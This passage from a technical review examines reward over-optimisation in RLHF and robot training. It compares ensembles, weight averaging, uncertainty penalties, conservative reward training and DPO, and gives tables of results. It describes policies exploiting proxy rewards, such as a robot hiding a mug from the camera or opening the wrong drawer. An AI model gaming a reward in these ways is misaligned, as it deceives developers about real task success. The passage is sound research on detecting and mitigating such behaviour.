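provided that the errors have light enough tails. For a single model choosing among 100 responses, the bound is the same as for five models with a correlation of 0.5 choosing among about 2,150. If the five models' errors were independent, the figure would be 10 billion. This is an upper limit on the loss and doesn't predict when over-optimisation will begin, but it shows how quickly correlation uses up the advantage.

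Afrin and Shihab prove that developers can't measure the models' shared error from how much the models disagree. If a response were one point worse than it seemed, and every model overrated it by one point more, the scores and the disagreement between them would stay the same. Developers need outside evidence of quality to distinguish the two cases.

If a stronger language model supplies that evidence, random errors in the model's scores look exactly like an error that all the ensemble's members share. Afrin and Shihab solve this by using two sources of evidence whose errors are independent, such as a programmed check and a separate judge, so that the errors cancel out when developers estimate the covariance.

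### Cheaper versions

An ordinary ensemble of five models takes about five times as much computing power to train and run as one. Most methods that need less computing power make the members share more of the network, which is likely to make their errors more alike.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three scoring layers on top of one shared network and used the minimum of the three scores. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, a policy trained with PPO against this ensemble reached about the same gold reward as one trained against three separate models, and both did better than a policy trained against a single model. The shared network needed one pass through the data, while each separate model needed three. But if the network represents two responses identically, each layer must give both responses the same score.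 Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge earlier work that found disagreement between layers of this kind was only weakly related to the size of the error.

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models and averages their weights into a single model. That model takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals, although developers still have to train them all. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model, but it works here because the reward models start from the same pretrained network and stay close enough together during fine-tuning.

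A simplified calculation by Ramé and colleagues suggests that weight averaging could suppress rarely learned features more than an ordinary ensemble does. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the fine-tuned models learn to use some feature. When many models' scores are averaged, that feature gets a weight proportional to $p$. When the models' weights are averaged instead, it gets $p^2$, because averaging reduces the feature once in the network and again in its scoring layer. A feature that 90% of the models learn goes from 0.9 to 0.81, while one that 20% learn goes from 0.2 to 0.04. This should help with mislabelled examples, which different models memorise in different ways. When the team flipped 25% of the labels, the weight-averaged model fit the wrong labels less closely than an ensemble did.

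The same calculation implies that weight averaging won't remove shared errors. If every model learns to reward length, $p$ is 1 and that feature keeps its full weight. Weight averaging also requires models with shared pretraining, so it can't use differences in pretraining, the source of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n experiments.

Ramé and colleagues averaged the weights of several reward models and used the result to train a policy on a summarising task. This policy beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The judge was the language model that had supplied the preference labels, so the comparisons would not reveal errors in those labels. Averaging ten models delayed the collapse in true reward, as measured by a separate reward model, but the peak was no higher than with six. Because of cost, the researchers tested ordinary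 ensembles with only two members. Averaging two models' weights also beat these ensembles.

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026; first released in December 2025) creates the diversity of an ensemble inside one model. It makes eight copies, called experts, of some of the network's layers. One expert is always active, and a router chooses two, four or six of the other seven for each token. After training on preferences, it merges the eight experts back into one set of layers by taking a weighted average. The always-active expert has a fixed weight of 0.75, and the method learns the other weights from 1,000 comparisons.

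With 1.1-billion-parameter reward models, training the merged model took about 2 hours, compared with 1 hour for an ordinary model and 4 hours for an ensemble of four. Scoring a batch of responses took 0.38 seconds with either the merged or the ordinary model, and 1.54 seconds with the ensemble.

The gains in quality were smaller. With six active experts, the resulting policy won 36% of comparisons with a policy trained on an ordinary reward model, lost 21% and tied the rest. It won 22% and lost 18% against a policy trained on the mean of four models. The policy with four active experts lost to that policy more often than it won. Gold reward still fell after its peak, though it stayed well above the level reached with the ordinary reward model.

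These reward models were also weak. On a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, the ordinary one agreed with human raters only 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing, and the best merged one agreed 57.6%. It is unclear whether merging would help a good reward model as much.

### Less favourable results from 2026

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, which needs only one reward model, with baselines including an ensemble of three reward models with a penalty for disagreement. The table shows how often each policy's responses beat reference responses, according to a gold model.

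| Task and policy | Before training | Single reward model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

On the instruction-following task, training on a single reward model made the policy worse. Using an ensemble prevented nearly all of that harm, but it provided little useful guidance, leaving the policy about as good as it was before training. On summaries, the ensemble did worse than the single reward model every time.

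Part of the reason could be that each ensemble member was smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size similar. That doesn't explain the worst result, because full-sized members gave 5.9% for the smallest policy. The ensemble also had only three members, and four of its six results come from a single training run. Even so, these results make it hard to believe that a disagreement penalty is a safe default.

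The reward in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) is closer to a success classifier, because it is the log-probability that a language model answers "Yes" when asked to evaluate a solution. The paper averaged this reward over four models from different developers while training one of them to solve school mathematics problems. The reward rose more smoothly than with one judge. Accuracy improved at first but later fell while the reward kept rising.

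An average of log-probabilities is already fairly strict. If three judges put the probability of "Yes" at 0.99 and the fourth puts it at 0.01, the average corresponds to a probability of only 0.31. Still, the average could have risen without any error shared by all four judges, because one of them was the model in training and its judgement could have shifted towards "Yes" as it learned. Repeating the experiment with four frozen judges would show whether they all accept the same wrong solutions.

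### What this implies for success classifiers

All of these experiments scored text, but the same arithmetic applies to a robot. Suppose each of five success classifiers wrongly accepts 5% of failures and wrongly rejects 5% of successes, and the robot gets a reward only if all five accept. If their errors are independent, the ensemble accepts about one failure in 3 million, but it also rejects 23% of successes. But if every classifier accepts the same 1% of failures, the ensemble accepts at least 1% of failures, and training will make those failures more common.

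Success classifiers built in the usual way are likely to share errors. Training five new scoring layers on one existing image network would take little compute, but all five classifiers would share that network's features, the operator's photographs and the cameras. If the arm hides the mug from the only camera, none of the classifiers has the information to determine whether the mug is on the coaster. Giving the classifiers different cameras would probably add more useful diversity than giving them different random seeds.

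Using different reward models might not be enough either. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, Robometer and RoboReward had the same fault, so combining their scores would probably not have helped. Before training, a developer could test the combined score by running Luo and colleagues' check on labelled attempts by the starting policy. Because the labels are independent of the models, they can reveal errors the models share, which disagreement between the models can't.

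## Does conservative scoring prevent exploitation?

Conservative scoring can keep a policy away from outcomes unlike anything in the reward model's data. It does little to prevent failures that resemble that data and that the reward model scores as successes with high confidence. It can also discourage new behaviour that would be an improvement.

Researchers call three different methods "conservative". An *uncertainty penalty* lowers the reward model's scores on unfamiliar inputs without changing the model itself. *Conservative reward training* trains the reward model to give low scores to inputs unlike its training data. *Conservative policy training* keeps the policy's behaviour close to the policy's own training data. These methods can fail in different ways, so a good result for one is weak evidence for the others.

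### Subtracting uncertainty from the score

The simplest penalised reward is

$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,u(x,y),$$

where $u$ estimates how uncertain the score is and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The variance rule for ensembles has this form, with disagreement between the models as $u$.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how strong the penalty should be. They treat the reward as a probability distribution and imagine an adversary who can replace it with a less favourable one, at a cost of $\beta$ for each nat of KL divergence. The worst the adversary can do is

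$$-\beta\log E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

With a large $\beta$ this is close to the mean reward, and as $\beta$ approaches zero it approaches the lowest possible reward. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it equals $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. The mean and minimum rules are therefore limits of one formula, and the variance rule approximates it.

The variance approximation can be inaccurate. In the earlier example, one of five success classifiers greatly overrated a blocked camera view. The variance rule scored that view −18.3, although the lowest of the five scores was −1.2. The exact formula at the same strength ($\beta = 1$) scored it −0.8, which is still well below the score for a real success.

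The reason to score pessimistically is that training pushes a policy toward images whose chance of success the classifier overestimates. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify it. Suppose a classifier's probability for an image could equally well be 0.01 or 0.99. The overall chance of success is 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.69. The average of the two logarithms is −2.31, and the pessimistic formula gives −3.92. Hahami and colleagues show that the ordinary way of averaging over the uncertainty, which takes the logarithm of the average probability, raises the reward above its mean, in this case from −2.31 to −0.69.

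### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Training several reward models is expensive, and Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, get an uncertainty estimate from just one. A typical language reward model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, the embedding $e$, and its score is a weighted sum of them, $\hat r = \phi^\top e$. Their method, AdvPO, assumes that the embedding is good and that the errors are in the weights $\phi$. The uncertainty is

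$$u = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = cI + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top,$$

where the sum covers every response in the reward model's training data, $b$ sets the width of the confidence region, and $c$ is a small constant.

For example, suppose every embedding has length 1 and points in one of several perpendicular directions, and $c = 1$. A response's uncertainty is $b/100$ if its direction appears 9,999 times in the data, $b/10$ if it appears 99 times, and $b$ if it never appears. The labels don't enter the formula, so a thousand wrongly labelled examples reduce the uncertainty as much as a thousand correctly labelled ones.

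AdvPO finds the single set of weights within the confidence region that gives the policy the lowest average score relative to acceptable reference responses. The resulting penalty is $b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}$, where $g$ is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses. This is less pessimistic than assuming a separate worst case for each response, because the same weights must apply to every response.

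The table shows how often AdvPO's responses won and lost against those of other methods, according to GPT-4 and human judges. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| AdvPO compared with | Dialogue, won / lost | Summaries, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with the same reference responses | 36% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
| The same uncertainty, as a penalty on each response | 36% / 25% | 67% / 30% |
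| Ensemble of three smaller reward models | 43% / 31% | 77% / 20% |

AdvPO won every comparison, but on summaries its lead over PPO shrank from 57 points to 16 when PPO also had the reference responses. Much of the gain on that task therefore seems to come from the reference responses rather than the uncertainty estimate. In a separate test with a gold model, the estimate rose as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards grew. This evidence is useful because the mathematical justification for the estimate assumes an infinitely wide network.

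### Penalising responses that a second network cannot predict

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity without the reward model's training data. They reverse a technique that encourages exploration by rewarding an agent for reaching states that a second network predicts badly. Their version penalises such outputs when a reward model picks the best of $n$ responses:

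1. Freeze the reward model and take the internal features $T(x,y)$ that one of its layers computes for a response.
2. Sample responses from the policy to a set of training questions. Nobody needs to label them.
3. Train a smaller network $P$ to predict those features, by minimising $\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2$.
4. For a new question, draw $n$ responses. Compute the reward and the prediction error for each, and put both on a common scale.
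5. Choose the response with the highest $\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2$.

The predictor should do well on typical responses and badly on unusual ones, so its error serves as a measure of uncertainty. Yu and colleagues trained it only on questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tested it on other GSM8K problems, harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the highest accuracy at any number of responses, followed by the accuracy at 512 responses.

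| Basis for choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the fall in accuracy and slightly raised its peak. On the other two tests, the penalty alone worked better than the penalty combined with the reward model's score. These results support avoiding unusual responses, but only the GSM8K result shows a penalty making a reward model's score more useful.

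Two further experiments help explain why the method works. When the second network predicted the features of a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's, accuracy at 512 responses never exceeded 74.9%, so the features have to reflect something about the task. Larger predictors had about half the error of smaller ones but gave lower accuracy, probably because they also predicted the features of unusual responses well.

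Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, a long wrong answer without the required final line fell from first place out of 1,000 to 996th with the penalty. In another, a short correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. The typical responses used to train the predictor presumably followed the format, so the penalty may favor correct formatting as well as correct answers.

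### Discounting updates that could easily reverse

In GRPO, a response that scores above its group's average becomes more likely and one below it becomes less likely, so the sign of the difference matters a great deal. Ono and colleagues ask how much the reward model's final weights would have to change for that sign to flip. If $A_j$ is the difference for response $j$, $h_j$ its feature vector and $\bar h$ the group's average feature vector, the smallest such change has size

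$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}.$$

The method multiplies each response's contribution to the update by $1 - \varepsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\Delta_j$ is the smallest change that flips the sign of the response's score relative to the group's average. Suppose two responses each score 0.5 above average, and their features lie at distances of 1 and 10 from the group's average. Their values of $\Delta_j$ are then 0.5 and 0.05. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first response keeps 80% of its weight. The second gets a weight of −1, so training makes it less likely even though it scored above average. The method resets $\varepsilon$ for each batch so that a chosen fraction of responses has a negative weight.

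This method doesn't need access to the reward model's training data and adds almost no time to training. Ono and colleagues compared it with AdvPO and with behaviour-supported regularisation, the earlier method that models where the reward model has data. The table gives win rates against reference responses, judged by a gold model.

| Task and policy | Ordinary training | AdvPO | Behaviour-supported | Sign-based weights |
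|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 21.0% | 47.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.9% | 58.1% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6% | 69.1% | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 89.9% | 90.0% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9% | 36.0% | 31.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 42.3% | 48.6% | 43.8% | 50.8% |

The sign-based weights gave the best result in five of the six settings. The gain was largest with the smallest policy and reward model, and gains tended to be larger when the reward model was trained on few preferences. With the larger models on summaries, ordinary training already worked well, leaving little to improve. The researchers used the gold model to choose the settings for every method, so a developer without one would probably see smaller gains.

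The method still needed the KL penalty. When the penalty's weight was only 0.001, true reward collapsed with or without the sign-based weights. The method also targets only errors in sign, and a large $\Delta_j$ means that the sign is stable, not that it is correct, so a response that the reward model overrates by a wide margin keeps nearly all of its weight.

### Training the reward model to give low scores

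In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) train the scoring model to give conservative scores rather than correct its scores afterwards. They study design problems, where a model learns from a fixed set of designs $x$ with measured values $y$, and an optimiser then searches for a new design with a high predicted value. As in reinforcement learning, the optimiser tends to find designs whose values the model overestimates.

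Each training step starts from a real design and changes it in 50 small steps, each of which raises the model's current score. The end points are the designs that an optimiser would be likely to find, and training pushes their scores down. Doing only that would also drag down the scores of good real designs, so training pushes the scores on real data up by the same weight. The full loss is

$$\alpha\Big(E_{x\sim\mu}[\hat f(x)] - E_{x\sim d}[\hat f(x)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,E_{(x,y)\sim d}\big[(\hat f(x)-y)^2\big],$$

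where $\mu$ is the distribution of end points, $d$ is the data, and $\alpha$ sets how conservative the model is.

To see what this does, suppose each design had its own independent score. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat f(x) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{d(x)} - 1\right).$$

The penalty on a design depends on how much more often it appears among the search's end points than in the data. In the mug task, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and success worth 1, the score of blocked views falls by 1.9 if they make up 1% of the data and 20% of the end points. The score of correct placements falls by only 0.02 if they make up 50% of the data and 60% of the end points.

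Trabucco and colleagues tested the conservative method on seven problems, including designing protein sequences, superconducting materials and robot bodies. It scored a normalised average of 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the mean of an ensemble and 0.750 for a single ordinary model. For the body of a four-legged robot, optimising against an ordinary model produced a design that scored 0.293, well below the 0.565 of the best design in the data. The conservative method produced designs that beat the best in the data on every problem.

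If $\alpha$ is large enough and the functions are smooth enough, the model's average score on the end points is provably no higher than their true average value. The guarantee covers only designs near the data. Trabucco and colleagues' optimiser stays in that range by taking 50 steps, the same number as the search takes during training. A policy that trains for thousands of updates could move much further, unless the reward model keeps training against it.

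Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, apply a similar idea to language models. Their search is simply best-of-n. At each step, the current reward model picks its favourite responses, and training lowers their scores relative to those of a reference policy while still fitting the human preferences:

$$\min_r\; E_{\text{best-of-}n}[r] - E_{\text{ref}}[r] + \beta\,L_{\text{preference}}(r).$$

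Like VICE, this method lowers the score of whatever optimisation currently produces, but the preference term counteracts this once a lower score would contradict the data. Summaries that the reward model selected as the best of several beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0% without the extra training. Xu and colleagues also trained a policy on the new reward model with no KL penalty, and the policy still performed well after moving far from its starting point.

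### Training the policy to stay near its data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed record of past behaviour. The algorithm estimates the future reward of each action. For an action that nobody took, the estimate is an extrapolation, and a policy that chooses the highest estimate will favour actions whose estimates are too high. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy would try such an action, get less reward than estimated and correct the estimate. Offline training has no such correction, so conservative methods lower the estimates for actions outside the data or avoid using those estimates.

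DPO with a large $\beta$ is similarly conservative. To fit a preference with 73% confidence, the policy must multiply the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by $e^{1/\beta}$. That is a factor of 25 at $\beta = 0.31$ but only 1.5 at $\beta = 2.38$, so a larger $\beta$ leaves the policy closer to where it started. One might expect the resulting policy to be a safe starting point for later training on a learned reward.

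Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report the opposite. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of $\beta$, then trained each version further on school mathematics questions. The average score of three small reward models served as the proxy reward, and the accuracy of the final answers as the true reward. They measured damage as the amount by which the proxy reward exceeded accuracy, each divided by its starting value, summed over training. The total was 31.1 at $\beta = 0.31$, 43.0 at $\beta = 1.00$ and 145.8 at $\beta = 2.38$.

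Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservative training makes the policy's responses less varied, that the reward models disagree more about these responses, and that further training exploits the disagreement. Disagreement did increase with $\beta$, from 1.80 to 2.09. But the variety of responses, measured by entropy, was almost the same in all three versions, and it rose slightly in the most conservative one during further training. The paper's proof also implies that entropy increases with $\beta$, the opposite of the claim it is meant to support.

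The measure of damage is a bigger problem. It ignores periods when accuracy is ahead of the proxy reward, which was the case for most of the training. In the least conservative run, the gap reached about minus 3 million. The formula divides by the starting value plus a constant of about 0.0000001, which prevents division by zero, so a gap that large could arise if accuracy started at zero and later reached about a third. The run's low damage would then mostly reflect a chance zero in the first accuracy measurement.

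The design also doesn't isolate offline training, because the same $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty in the later stage. With only three values of $\beta$, damage would rise in perfect order by chance one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they need more values and more model families.

The study is therefore weak evidence that conservative training makes reward hacking worse, but it does draw attention to a gap in the usual argument. DPO keeps a policy close to its reference policy, but this doesn't guarantee that the new reward model is accurate on that policy's behaviour, which is what matters in the later stage.

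### New behaviour is also unfamiliar

Any method that penalises unfamiliar outcomes will also penalise unfamiliar outcomes that are good. Suppose the mug robot's usual placement scores 0.80 with an uncertainty of 0.02, a new and more reliable placement scores 0.95 with an uncertainty of 0.20, and a blocked view scores 0.99 with an uncertainty of 0.30. Without a penalty, the blocked view ranks first. Subtracting the uncertainty gives 0.78, 0.75 and 0.69, so the policy keeps its usual placement, which avoids the exploit but also misses the improvement. With half the penalty, the new placement would rank first, by only 0.01 over the blocked view. A developer could find that setting only by already knowing that the new placement was a real improvement and the blocked view was not.

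Conservative reward training has the same drawback. If correct placements made up 1% of the mug data and 60% of the search's end points, the formula would lower their score by 5.9, more than it lowered the blocked view's score. That would steer the search away from correct placements. Trabucco and colleagues warn that if $\alpha$ is too large, the optimiser can't move away from the data.

Too much caution can reduce performance. In Ono and colleagues' tests, the Qwen2.5 3B policy's win rate on summaries was 89.9% with ordinary training but 63.1% with behaviour-supported regularisation. On a DNA design problem, Trabucco and colleagues' conservative model scored 0.945, slightly below the 0.977 of an ordinary one.

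Conservative scoring is likely to do the most harm when a robot rarely succeeds. Yu and colleagues base their penalty on a predictor that learns what is typical from the policy's own output. If 88% of a robot's attempts are ordinary failures, these would dominate the predictor's training, and the penalty would probably favour more of them.

### A false success that is already familiar

The drawer experiment shows that pessimism can miss scoring errors on familiar outcomes. Even before reinforcement learning, Luo and colleagues' robot opened the wrong drawer almost as often as it succeeded, and Robometer gave wrong-drawer attempts an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes. A predictor trained on the robot's own attempts would have many examples of both outcomes, so its error should be similarly low for each, and subtracting that error would leave their scores nearly equal.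 Lowering the wrong-drawer score to the overall average of 0.32 would require a penalty 0.29 larger than that for a typical attempt, but the familiarity of these attempts gives no reason for a larger penalty.

Nobody has tried conservative reward training on this task, but it would face a related problem. Robometer's scores depend little on which drawer the instruction names, so lowering the score for pulling the upper drawer would tend to lower the score for pulling the middle one too, unless the data included examples that distinguished them.

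Keeping the policy close to its starting point doesn't solve the problem either. Training on Robometer's scores raised wrong-drawer failures from 14% to about 25% and successes from 17% to about 27%. By the earlier formula, the rise in failures requires a KL divergence of at least about 0.04 nats per attempt, and the rise in successes requires at least about 0.03. A limit strict enough to prevent the extra failures would also prevent most of the improvement.

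Changing the reward increased success more, even though the policy moved further from its starting point. In the study with the other starting policy, Luo and colleagues multiplied Robometer's score by the output of their classifier trained on labelled attempts. Policies trained on this combined reward ended 2.38 nats per decision from the starting policy, compared with 2.15 for policies trained on Robometer alone. Success rose by 15.5 points with the combined reward and 8.4 with Robometer alone, and wrong-drawer failures did not increase.
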